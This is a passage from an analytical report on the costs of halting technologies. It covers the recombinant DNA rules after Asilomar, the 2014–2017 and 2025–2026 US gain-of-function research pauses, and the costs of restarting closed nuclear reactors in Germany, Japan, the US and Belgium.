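The rules thus affected who won the race, and by what method, more than when it ended. Yi suggests that another group might have won if there had been no Asilomar. If the UCSF group had been free to start on the human gene in March 1977 and had needed another year to get bacteria to make the protein, it would have finished about six months before Genentech. The extra year is a guess, but even an optimistic guess implies a delay of only months. Diabetics could already buy insulin from pigs and cattle, so the harm to patients was probably small. The synthetic method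 was also useful in itself, and Yi describes the patents on it as fundamental to the biotechnology industry.

### Why did NIH take until the end of 1978 to relax the rules?

Some reassuring evidence existed from the start. At Asilomar two British bacteriologists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for people to think such evidence through. In 1977 scientists at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that there was no serious danger of turning K-12 into a harmful gut bacterium.

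Researchers at NIH also tested the danger directly by putting DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus itself. Biologists meanwhile discovered that animal genes contain stretches of DNA, called introns, that a cell must remove before it can make a protein. Bacteria lack the machinery to remove introns, so a random piece of animal DNA was less likely to make them produce something harmful. Nobody fell ill as laboratories did more experiments.

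The rules slowed efforts to learn how dangerous recombinant organisms were. Scientists had to make a kind of organism to find out whether it was dangerous, but they could do the experiments that looked most dangerous in only a few laboratories, or not at all. Fredrickson wrote in his memoir that the Asilomar restrictions had "paradoxically hobbled" efforts to determine the actual risks.

Despite the new evidence, NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. Walters argues that the main fault of the 1976 guidelines was their lack of a clear procedure for timely revision, more than their strictness. Anyone who proposed a change could seem to be attacking a fixed code. Walters adds that an activist health secretary and members of Congress who wanted a new regulatory agency may also have slowed revision. By early 1979 even Maxine Singer, who had helped raise the alarm in 1973,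 was complaining that the RAC was starting to look like a "ponderous" regulator.

The National Library of Medicine says the 1976 guidelines included a provision for amending them. This does not necessarily contradict Walters, because guidelines can allow amendments without setting a timetable or a standard of evidence for them. The governments behind the Montreal Protocol, by comparison, scheduled reviews in advance.

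Once NIH began revising the rules, it could move quickly because it already had a standing committee of experts, the RAC, and did not need a new law. In late 1978 the health secretary had prompted NIH to add members from outside science to the committee, which made its decisions easier for the public to accept. In 1980 and 1981 some of Asilomar's organisers proposed abolishing the RAC and making the rules voluntary, but Fredrickson kept the committee and loosened the rules further. By about 1982 NIH had handed most of the remaining oversight to local institutions, and the RAC soon turned to experiments that put genes into people, as *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2021) recounts.

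### How long was the delay?

Walters gives little calculation to support the estimate of two or three years at most. The foreword cites the slow revisions of 1978 and 1980, the rapid relaxation that followed, and the similar timing in other countries. Walters does not list the discoveries that were delayed or describe how the field would have developed without the rules. As a former RAC member who considered the committee a model for other fields, Walters also had some reason to judge its costs leniently.

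If scientists put off an experiment in July 1974 and could not do it until the rules changed at the end of 1978, it was delayed by about four and a half years. Few experiments can have been delayed that long, because researchers could use a high-containment laboratory, a weakened strain or, as at Genentech, a different method. Work on plasmids from closely related bacteria lost little or no time. A rough estimate of two or three years' delay is therefore plausible for research on animal viruses and human genes, but probably too high for the field as a whole.

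Berg's earlier decision to stop the SV40 experiment seems to have delayed the research by less than a year. His department had the necessary techniques by the middle of 1972, and Cohen and Boyer cloned DNA in March 1973. The decision mattered more to Mertz, who lost the chance to be the first to clone DNA.

Participants who complained about the episode usually did not quantify the delay. Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations, the Science History Institute's magazine. Boyer remembered Asilomar as a nightmare, and Cohen compared the mood to a witch hunt in which people were afraid to disagree. Berg, who later defended the process, wrote to a senator in 1977 that it had become "nightmarish and disastrous". By then, public controversy left him hardly any time for research.

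The losses also include his time and that of Fredrickson, who estimated that recombinant DNA took up at least half of his working time as NIH director from 1976 to 1978. Universities also had to build secure laboratories, although these remained useful for other work.

A large part of the delay was probably avoidable. More than a year passed between the Falmouth meeting and the first major relaxation of the rules. If the research lost two or three years at most, slow revision of the rules may account for a third of that or more. Public consultation would have taken some of that year anyway, and NIH would have faced the same political pressure under any procedure.

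### What did the caution achieve?

The moratorium prevented little or no harm, because recombinant organisms turned out to be safe. Berg and Singer (1995) accepted that the scientists who had seen no risk were right. Researchers had done millions of experiments in 20 years without any documented harm to public health. They had also learned that species exchange DNA in nature, which removed much of the fear about crossing a natural barrier between species.

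It is less clear whether the scientists should have known this in 1974. Walters argues that they had no firm basis for estimating the danger, and Grace found that experts still disagree. The seven-month halt is easy to defend because it was short, covered only some experiments and gave people time to think. Keeping the strict rules through 1978 is harder to defend, since NIH had much better evidence by then.

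Better laboratory safety was a benefit whether or not the danger was real. Many newcomers to the field were biochemists with little training in handling microbes. They worked with viruses on open benches and moved cultures by sucking them into glass tubes, with only a cotton plug to protect their mouths. Berg told Grace that the improvement in safety was among Asilomar's most important results.

The larger claim is that openness won public trust and kept Congress from passing a restrictive law. Members of Congress drafted several bills, but none passed. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) treats the first NIH guidelines as proof that scientists can regulate themselves, and credits researchers' willingness to stop exciting work and talk to outsiders. If the claim is right, the benefit was considerable, because Congress would have found it harder to loosen a statute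 than NIH did to revise its guidelines.

However, the scientists' warning also helped create the demand for a law. Fredrickson describes more than half a decade of recrimination before relations between scientists and the public recovered. Berg told Grace that people lost interest in banning the research once they saw its commercial prospects. Trust may also have weakened support for a ban, but its effect is hard to separate from that of hopes for new drugs and companies.

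### Patents and other questions left off the agenda

At the opening session of Asilomar, Baltimore said that the meeting would not discuss the genetic engineering of people or the military uses of the technique. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (2025), a study of the debates in Germany and the United States, finds that the press was already discussing human genetic engineering widely in the early 1970s. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and who would control the research, but they did not invite him. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter asking for public participation and a longer moratorium, but the meeting did not formally discuss the letter.

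Berg and Baltimore told Grace that keeping to scientific questions was essential to the meeting's success. They were probably right that a broader meeting would not have reached agreement in four days. But the narrow agenda meant that the people with the most to gain from the research decided which of its risks to consider. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were not.

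The Asilomar agenda also left out financial interests. In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer had signed the call for a halt, Stanford applied for a patent on their method. The legal deadline was close, and Niels Reimers, the university's licensing manager, had pressed it to apply. Yi shows that Berg knew about the application before Asilomar and feared that publicity would distract people from safety. Most others in the field learned of it only later. When Robert Helling, a co-author of the first cloning paper, asked Cohen about the application at the meeting, Cohen refused to discuss it.

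Stanford argued that the patent would make the research safer because the university could require licensed companies to follow the NIH rules, though Reimers conceded at the time that safety depended mainly on scientists' own restraint. Yi finds little evidence that the licence requirement worked. The best-known breach of the rules happened at UCSF, part of the University of California, which shared the patent with Stanford.

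The moratorium had stopped some experiments, but the competition to own the results continued. Morrow, the first author of the paper on frog DNA, asked how Stanford could patent work that NIH had largely paid for, and refused to sign away his claim as an inventor. Neither he nor Mertz ever received legal recognition as an inventor of the technique.

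## What did the 2014–2017 gain-of-function funding pause cost, and what did it settle?

The US pause on funding certain gain-of-function experiments affected 21 research projects, 10 of which received exceptions. Nobody has measured the loss well, but it was probably modest, because few projects stopped and some laboratories could spend their grants on other work. The government used the time to design a review procedure for the riskiest experiments but never settled which experiments those were. In 2025 a new administration suspended a much wider range of research under its own definition.

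### What gain-of-function research is

The U.S. Government (2014), in its answers to common questions about the pause, defined gain of function as any modification of a biological agent that gives it new or enhanced activity. This definition covers a lot of ordinary biology. Discover gives the example of altering a vaccine strain to produce a higher yield, and Genentech's alteration of bacteria to make insulin also fits.

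The dispute concerns a small part of this work, in which scientists make a dangerous pathogen more harmful or better at spreading. In 2016 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government, proposed calling it "gain-of-function research of concern". According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), the board used the term for research that might create a pathogen able to cause a pandemic because it spreads easily and causes severe disease.

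Scientists do these experiments to learn which changes would let an animal virus spread among people, so that health officials can watch for those changes in nature. Opponents fear that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory or that someone could use the published results to make a weapon.

### From bird flu to the funding pause

In 2011 two research groups announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch respiratory diseases much as people do. H5N1 sometimes infects people but does not spread easily between them. Many scientists questioned whether the knowledge was worth the risk, and in early 2012 researchers agreed to pause this kind of work.

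Before the funding pause, researchers had halted their work voluntarily, as in the recombinant DNA moratorium. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they resumed in January 2013 and that the government issued new rules for risky pathogen research a month later.

The US government imposed the 2014 pause after several accidents that year at federal laboratories, including some at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Officials said the accidents had made them reconsider the risks. From 17 October, the government released no new funding for experiments that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them by the respiratory route. It chose these viruses because all three can cause serious illness and a pandemic.

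During the pause, scientists could still study natural strains, work with isolated genes and build computer models. The government stopped work under existing contracts but only asked grant holders to pause. Laboratories that used private or foreign money could carry on.

### How many projects stopped?

NIH first wrote to the leaders of 18 projects and asked them to work out whether the pause applied to their experiments. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that when the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins told the New York Times it had affected 21 projects, and that 10 of them, on influenza or MERS, had received exceptions. That leaves 11 without one.

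The head of the funding agency could grant an exception only by stating in writing that the research was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. The case was strong for some projects. MERS was killing people in the Middle East at the time, and a rule against making a virus more harmful to any mammal can also stop scientists from developing laboratory animals in which to test vaccines. The rule also applied to every influenza virus, including mild ones. Exceptions let officials correct a rule that was broader than its purpose, but the agencies that granted them also funded the research, and critics attacked this arrangement for the next decade.

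Some laboratories kept their grants during the pause. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a record kept by the emergency-preparedness office of the US health department (HHS), describes two projects that had passed scientific review in 2013. When the pause stopped them, the funds went to other research within the same awards. NIH referred both projects for a new safety review in 2018 and released funding for them in 2019, more than four years after the pause began.

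These are the only paused projects in the record. The other nine may have ended, changed direction or fallen outside the definition the government adopted in 2017.

### What did the lost time cost?

No study properly measures how the pause affected publications, careers or the development of vaccines and drugs. A good study would compare the paused laboratories with similar ones over several years, but the pause covered so few projects that any effect would be hard to distinguish from chance.

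As a rough upper limit, eleven projects halted for 38 months would have lost about 35 years of work between them, plus whatever time the other ten spent waiting for exceptions. The true figure is probably lower, because the pause often covered only some of a project's experiments. The grant money was not lost if it paid for other useful research.

In *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, researchers described delay and frustration more than lasting loss. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, mentioned colleagues whose work was in limbo and the time they spent justifying it. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the bird flu studies, had found a partial substitute by investigating a related question without live virus, and now planned to propose the experiments the pause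 had prevented.

The value of the delayed knowledge is disputed. GAO searched for literature from 2019 to 2024 on the risks and benefits of this research and found 11 relevant publications, of which seven were commentaries and only two were research articles. Of the eight experts it interviewed, seven said the research had advanced scientific knowledge, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. One supporter said scientists had used the research to test a COVID-19 vaccine quickly. An opponent said that medical countermeasures respond to threats found in nature, and that a dangerous mutation made in a laboratory may never appear there. If the opponents are right, the pause delayed little research that would have protected people.

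The benefit of the pause is even harder to measure. GAO found no outbreak in the literature it reviewed that was identified as definitely resulting from this research. But one of the eight experts believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and another thought a laboratory accident was possible.

Very small changes in the probability of a pandemic matter when the potential loss is so large. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a leading opponent of gain-of-function research, puts the possible damage at tens of trillions of dollars (quoted in Britschgi 2025, *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*). If a pandemic cost $10 trillion, reducing its probability by one in a million would be worth $10 million, and reducing it by one in 100,000 would be worth $100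 million. No available evidence can show which reduction is closer to the pause's actual effect, so nobody can say whether the pause was worth its cost.

### What the government did with three years

Officials had planned a 12-month pause while they drew up a policy. NSABB commissioned a 1,000-page risk–benefit assessment and a paper on ethics, and the National Academies held two public symposia. The board made its final recommendations in June 2016. The White House published guidance for departments in January 2017, and HHS adopted its own framework on 19 December, the day NIH lifted the pause. About 18 of the pause's 38 months therefore passed after the board had finished. Much of the delay over the recombinant DNA rules also came after the experts had reported.

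The new framework covered any pathogen, not just the three in the pause, but its threshold was high. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) limits it to research likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that is probably both highly virulent and highly transmissible, with the potential for uncontrollable spread.

NIH staff looked for such proposals among those they were considering for funding and referred them to a panel at HHS. The panel applied eight criteria. Among other things, the potential benefits had to justify the risks, the laboratory had to be able to respond quickly to an accident, and there had to be no equally effective but safer way to answer the scientific question.

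Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard who had long argued for tighter control, called the framework "a small step forward" but saw a weakness in the last of these criteria. If the question is whether one particular strain could evolve to spread between ferrets, only a dangerous experiment can answer it with certainty, so a proposal that asks this will always meet that criterion. Lipsitch thought such questions were not very useful, because every strain in nature is different.

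Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University would have preferred to see the framework working before the pause ended. Michael Osterholm, a former NSABB member, thought the experiments could be done safely but worried that the framework lacked guidance on how much detail scientists should publish.

### Why did the panel review only four projects?

From the end of 2017 until 2024, the HHS panel reviewed four projects. It accepted the two that the pause had stopped, provided the researchers made changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. It also concluded that no safer method would have worked as well, a finding Lipsitch had expected. The panel rejected the enhanced-pathogen work in the other two projects, which NIH referred in 2019 and 2024. NIH funded the rest of the 2019 project and none of the 2024 one.

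The HHS record shows that the panel demanded changes or refused funding in every case it reviewed, contrary to Britschgi's claim that it let almost all the experiments proceed without modification. The more serious question is how many projects should have reached the panel but did not.

Defenders of the system can argue that four is about right. NIH told GAO that each year it supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects involving agents covered by its rules on dual-use research, meaning work that someone could misuse. Few of these would have met the framework's much higher threshold. Applicants whose work did meet it could also remove the risky part before NIH referred the project, and the count does not include those changes. Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH official, told a Senate committee that American oversight was imperfect but arguably the most rigorous in the world.

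Critics blame the way NIH chose which projects to refer. Their main example is NIH-funded research on bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. According to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, NIH managers flagged some of the proposed experiments during the pause, but an internal committee allowed them. Britschgi adds that the HHS panel never reviewed this work after 2017. NIH had judged that the pause did not cover the experiments, so the disagreement is partly about what the rule meant.

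A low count might also mean that the rules discouraged scientists from applying. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that researchers whose work might qualify found the review system slow, opaque and restrictive.

The public record cannot show how much each explanation contributed, because HHS does not publish how many proposals its staff screened or how many applicants changed their plans. GAO recommended in January 2026 that HHS publish more, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. The best evidence is a later review by NSABB (2023), which concluded that the framework's definitions were "too narrow". This finding is more credible because the same board had proposed the underlying concept in 2016. The definitions were probably one reason for the low number, whether or not NIH also applied them leniently.

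### The suspension of 2025

In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy that combined the rules for enhanced pathogens with those for dual-use research. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that Lipsitch gave it an A minus and called it clearer and more specific than the old guidance. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told the White House science office to revise or replace that policy within 120 days. The order also required agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Universities had already drawn up plans and procedures to comply with the existing policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

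The order's definition covers research that makes any infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. The research must also be able to cause "significant societal consequences" and must seek or achieve at least one of seven outcomes, which include resistance to treatment, a change in the species the agent can infect, and the revival of an extinct pathogen. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), dated 18 June, gave grant holders until 30 June to check their own projects and ruled out exceptions like those that had freed 10 projects from the 2014 pause.

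NIH officials then disagreed about which projects to list. Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute identified projects that might meet the definition, then removed those they decided did not. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list. In a statement republished in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said the staff had acted inappropriately in deciding which projects met the definition.

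NIH suspended more than 40 awards in July 2025. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and other diseases, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among them. It also reported that Memoli had sent the White House a letter flagging another 172 awards for possible suspension.

The list angered people on both sides. In a letter organised by the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025), 40 organisations said the suspensions made it harder to develop treatments and tests. Opponents of gain-of-function research complained that the list included almost no virus projects, but did include work on bacteria and fungi that posed little danger to the public. Ebright accused the officials in charge of virology of failing to report dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu. NIH confirmed in a statement that staff shortened the list, but this does not show that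 they meant to protect virologists. They may have read the definition more narrowly.

### The ban of July 2026

The White House missed its 2 September 2025 deadline for the policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the policy until August, said officials had argued over how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the rules on national security grounds. The policy appeared on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late.

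*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that seeks or achieves any of the seven outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so, if the research could seriously harm society. Research that "could potentially" lead to such an outcome must go to a new independent review body, whose task is to make sure it does not fall under the ban. The 2017 panel, by contrast, could approve work on an enhanced pathogen if it thought the benefits justified the risks.

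Institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science money for up to five years. Those that receive federal money must also report any such research that others pay for. The government cannot stop privately funded work without a new law, although it plans to explore one.

Supporters have a good case for the independent body. Jay Bhattacharya, NIH's director, argued that funding agencies would no longer be judging their own work, which had been the main complaint about the 2017 framework. The policy also covers any pathogen, addressing NSABB's objection that the old definitions were too narrow, and the White House must review it at least every four years. It explicitly allows the development of vaccines and other countermeasures. When Trump signed the order, Bhattacharya had said that gain-of-function research does not protect people from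 pandemics and that the public should be able to refuse the risk.

Critics think the ban covers too much. The American Society for Microbiology said that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

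Even Lipsitch, now at Stanford, told Science that officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, pointed out that scientists cannot always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. This objection is serious because the line between banned and reviewable research depends on how likely a dangerous outcome is, and an institution that guesses wrong can lose its funding.

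Forty suspended projects were still on hold after the policy appeared, and NIH had since suspended at least several more, according to Reardon's article, which 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) carries in Chinese translation. About half of the 40 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics. Others studied antibodies and did not use a pathogen directly.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the suspension will end once agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up the review body. The body was due by late October, but by early December ASPR had not published details of how it would work.

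### Did the unsettled definition make the second halt costlier?

The 2014 pause named three kinds of virus and two properties, so NIH could identify most of the affected projects within weeks, and its count rose only from 18 to 21. Under the 2025 order, the number of awards at risk ranged from about 40 to more than 210, depending on how officials read it. NIH officials with access to the same grant files disagreed about which projects to suspend. Their disagreement suggests that critics were right to call the order's definitions vague, a charge that Biosafety Now, which campaigns for tighter rules, dismissed as "nonsense".

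The 2025 suspension also stopped more work. By July 2026, its first 40 projects had lost up to 40 years of work combined. The 11 projects without exceptions in the earlier pause lost about 35 years of work combined, although that pause lasted more than three years. These totals don't measure the value of the work, and a year of tuberculosis research may be worth more or less to the public than a year of bird flu research.

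Vague wording only partly explains the pause's breadth. The administration chose to cover every pathogen and refuse exceptions, and a clear definition could have been just as broad. The vagueness probably did more to misdirect the pause than to broaden it. If Ebright is right about the virus projects, NIH halted work that few people feared while the research that had prompted the order continued, so the country suffered much of the disruption of a halt but gained little of the safety.

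Some of this cost was avoidable. The 2024 policy was ready to take effect and would have widened the rules without stopping whole projects in advance. Critics said its main flaw was that funding agencies would still decide which proposals needed stricter review. The government could have let the policy take effect and added an independent review body later, while the tuberculosis research continued.

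## What does it cost to return to an abandoned technology?

Reversing a nuclear phase-out costs least while the reactors are still running. In 2025 Belgium took two working reactors offline for about three months each to prepare them for another ten years of operation, whereas an American company has spent more than four years reviving a closed one. In Germany, where dismantling is well under way, supporters of a return expect it to cost between €1 billion and €4.4 billion per reactor, but the reactors' owners do not want to attempt it.

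### Germany's argument over a restart

In January 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz called Germany's nuclear phase-out a "serious strategic mistake". In March he said he regretted the decision but that it was "irreversible", according to Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany's nuclear phaseout 'irreversible' but experts disagree*. The obstacle is partly political. Before the 2025 election his Christian Democrats had talked of reactivating some reactors, but their coalition partners, the Social Democrats, refused. The far-right AfD would supply the votes to change the law, but Merz has ruled out working with it.

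The German nuclear industry association KernD says that up to six reactors could run again within three to five years, for €1 billion to €3 billion each, according to World Nuclear News' *German nuclear association calls for restart of reactors*. KernD's members include Framatome and Westinghouse, which could expect much of the work. In June 2026, a study by the Radiant Energy Group and the German pro-nuclear group Nuklearia raised the number of reactors that could be restarted to 14. Several former plant managers endorsed the study in a letter to the government, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*.

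AfD politicians have quoted Radiant's detailed figures in two parliamentary papers. *Stopp des Rückbaus und anschließende Wiederinbetriebnahme der Kernkraftwerke* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2026) is a state parliament paper, and *Aktueller Stand des Rückbaus deutscher Kernkraftwerke* (Schmidt, Holm and colleagues, 2026) is a question to the federal government.

| Estimate by | What would restart | Cost | Time |
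|---|---|---|---|
| KernD | Up to six reactors | €1–3 billion each | 3–5 years |
| Radiant | Neckarwestheim 2 | €1.7 billion | 47 months |
| Radiant | Philippsburg 2 | €4.4 billion | 63 months |
| Radiant | 12 gigawatts in total | About €19 billion | "A few years" |

EnBW, which owns both plants in the table, says that a restart would be unprofitable and that dismantling is practically irreversible. The state government of Baden-Württemberg agrees, and told the AfD in August that forcing an unwilling company to run a reactor would be irresponsible. According to KernD's *Rückkehr zur Kernenergie* (2026), the federal energy minister, Katherina Reiche, wants Germany to use nuclear technology again in the form of small new reactors, but rejects a return to the old ones.

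In May 2026, every party on the German Bundestag's environment committee except the AfD voted against an AfD motion to stop dismantling closed nuclear plants and study restarting them. The committee's report, *Einsetzung einer Expertenkommission zur Prüfung der Wiederinbetriebnahme abgeschalteter Kernkraftwerke* (2026), records the Greens' complaint that all the cost estimates came from lobby groups and none from the plants' owners.

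EnBW's refusal is puzzling if Radiant's estimates are right. Radiant expects electricity from Neckarwestheim 2 to cost €42 per megawatt-hour, compared with a wholesale price of about €90 in 2025. If the reactor ran for 30 years at Radiant's higher interest rate, rebuilding would account for only about €14 of the €42. Rebuilding could therefore cost more than four times the estimate before the electricity cost more than €90. Philippsburg 2, whose electricity would cost €66, could go over budget by about 75 per cent before reaching the same limit. The Greens pointed to Flamanville 3, a new French reactor whose cost rose sevenfold, from €3.3 billion to €23.7 billion. A similar increase would push the cost of electricity from either German reactor well above €90.

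The €90 price is also too generous an assumption, because 12 gigawatts of extra supply would push prices down. The former managers blame the rules, which they say give the owners no incentive to run reactors. Another explanation is that EnBW, which knows the state of its plants best, expects a much higher cost. It may also doubt that a later government would let it finish the project, given that Germany changed the reactors' closing dates in 2002, 2010, 2011 and 2022.

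The debate over nuclear power continues. On 25 November 2026, experts convened by the German think tank R21 called for a larger role for nuclear power, according to Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026). After pro-nuclear parties won Spain's election, Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) described Germany as the big open question in Europe's return to nuclear power.

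### What a closed reactor loses, and in what order

An abandoned reactor first loses its operating licence. Germany's last three reactors lost the right to generate electricity on 15 April 2023, and every closed plant there now has a decommissioning permit instead. German law bars new licences and requires owners to dismantle their plants without delay, so parliament would have to change the law even to pause dismantling.

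In *Argumente gegen eine Wiederinbetriebnahme der abgeschalteten Atomkraftwerke*, Germany's federal environment ministry (BMUV) argues that permission to restart the closed nuclear plants would not be enough. Owners would have to replace many central parts, which would require new licences, environmental assessments across Europe and proof that the plants meet current safety standards. Renneberg (2025), in a legal opinion on an anti-nuclear group's website, concludes that the old plants cannot meet those standards. Parliament could amend the Atomic Energy Act, but the ministry says the safety standard comes from the constitution, which is much harder to change.

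Fuel is easier to replace, because an owner can order more. But used fuel becomes waste, and the companies' payments into Germany's waste fund covered only fixed amounts of waste from each plant, so someone would have to pay for any additional waste.

Trained staff leave or retire. Thousands of people worked in German reactors before the phase-out, and the ministry warns that those who remain are ageing. The former managers reply that the expertise survives because reactors of German or similar design are running or under construction in Spain, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Brazil and Argentina. Both can be right, because an engineer from a similar plant would understand the design, but a whole crew would still have to learn the particular reactor.

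**Supplier contracts** move from maintenance firms to dismantling firms when the owner decides to take the reactor apart. The ministry expects owners to demand compensation for stopping the dismantling firms. The main manufacturers are still in business. Westinghouse, which is helping to dismantle German reactors, said publicly in April 2026 that Germany could return to nuclear power by 2030.

**The plant** itself is the last thing to be lost, but its quality becomes uncertain before dismantling begins. Once a component no longer has a safety function, the owner can stop the strict inspections that showed it was fit for use. Workers then clean radioactive deposits out of the cooling circuit, which the ministry says can be irreversible, and start removing equipment. They have removed all four main coolant pumps and the steam lines to the turbine at Isar 2, and are removing the main coolant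 pipes and pumps at Neckarwestheim 2.

Philippsburg 2 no longer has fuel or cooling towers. A converter station that brings wind power from northern Germany now stands on the site, and EnBW is building a large battery there. A restart would have to work around the converter station and the battery.

The ministry says that beyond some unspecified stage, rebuilding would probably count as building a new plant. Germany may already have reached that stage legally, since the ministry thinks a restart needs new licences. The financial threshold probably comes later, when workers remove the reactor pressure vessel, the thick steel container that holds the fuel. Radiant's estimate for Philippsburg 2 assumes the existing vessel and reactor building can stay. Jens Spahn, who leads the Christian Democrats in parliament, has put the cost of a new plant abroad at €30 billion to €50 billion, so even an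 expensive restart could be much cheaper than building from scratch.

The ministry makes one mistake in its case against a restart, which is to count the money already spent on decommissioning, a sunk cost.

### Japan's idle reactors

Japan shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima accident but let owners apply to restart them. By June 2026, 15 of the country's 54 reactors had restarted (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*). Fewer than 15 may be running on any given day, because reactors stop for inspections and refuelling.

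The latest reactor to restart was the sixth at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, in January 2026. It had been idle for 13 years and 10 months (*Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026*, 2026). The reactor's owner, TEPCO, also ran the Fukushima plant. TEPCO added filtered vents, which trap radioactive material when operators have to release pressure, and devices to prevent hydrogen explosions.

The idle years probably cost more than the electricity company spent on upkeep. At 80 per cent of capacity, this 1,356-megawatt reactor would have produced about 131 TWh over that time, almost as much as all of Germany's reactors generated in 2010. Japan had to burn other fuels or use less electricity instead.

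Keeping a plant does not guarantee that it will restart. Chubu Electric spent years seeking permission to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, then withdrew its application in September 2026 after a scandal over falsified earthquake data. Reactors that do restart produce more waste. The spent-fuel pool at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's sixth reactor is already 88 per cent full, and Japan has nowhere to put the fuel permanently.

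Higher electricity prices after the shutdown may also have caused deaths. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) report that prices rose because power companies replaced nuclear electricity with fossil fuels. People then used less energy, and more of them died in very cold weather. The economists concluded that higher prices had killed more people than the accident.

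In a 2020 summary, Neidell and colleagues put deaths from the evacuation at 1,232 and cited a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation. They wrote that if their results held for the whole country, deaths due to higher prices would probably exceed those from the accident within four years. That implies more than 300 deaths a year from higher prices.

The finding about cold weather is stronger than the comparison with the accident. The national figure is extrapolated from the places studied to the rest of Japan, where homes and winters may differ. The abstract of the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), keeps the cold-weather result but drops the comparison.

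The comparison also does not show whether Japan should have stopped its reactors. The evacuation deaths were already unavoidable once the accident happened. The case for the shutdown depends on how many deaths it prevented by making another accident less likely, which nobody can observe. The estimate also omits one harm of the shutdown, deaths from the extra air pollution. Such deaths made up most of the cost of Germany's exit. The government could have avoided some of the deaths by helping people pay for heating while the reactors stayed off.

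### Palisades, a restart after closure

Palisades, an 805-megawatt reactor in Michigan, closed in May 2022 after about 50 years. Its owner sold it to Holtec, which planned to dismantle it. Workers removed the fuel within weeks, but Holtec soon decided to restart the reactor instead. Dismantling had barely begun, and the plant had been licensed to run until 2031, so Holtec could ask regulators to restore its permission to operate.

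The restart has still been slow. Holtec began loading fuel in late August 2026 and stopped when one fuel assembly tilted out of position. Engineers designed and built a machine to retrieve it, which took two weeks. In late October, US energy secretary Chris Wright hoped for a restart by the end of November (Arney, 2026, *U.S. Energy Secretary says Palisades will restart by end of 2026*).

On 30 November the Palisades reactor had all 204 fuel assemblies in place but was still in cold shutdown, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). Holtec had yet to finish testing, to heat and pressurise the cooling system, and to start the nuclear reaction. It expects the plant to run for at least another 30 years.

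The US Energy Department agreed in 2024 to lend Holtec up to $1.52 billion to restart Palisades. The loan comes to about $1,900 per kilowatt of capacity and covers only part of the cost. Radiant's estimate for Neckarwestheim 2 comes to only about €1,300 per kilowatt, although workers there have removed far more equipment. Large reactors usually cost less per kilowatt, which may explain part of the gap. Radiant also expects to finish in less than four years, while Palisades has taken more than four and a half since it closed. Radiant's German figures therefore look optimistic.

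### What Belgium's repeal changed

In May 2025 Belgium's parliament voted by a large majority to repeal a 2003 law that required all seven of the country's reactors to close and banned new ones. Three reactors had already shut, and two more, Tihange 1 and Doel 2, closed by December despite the repeal.

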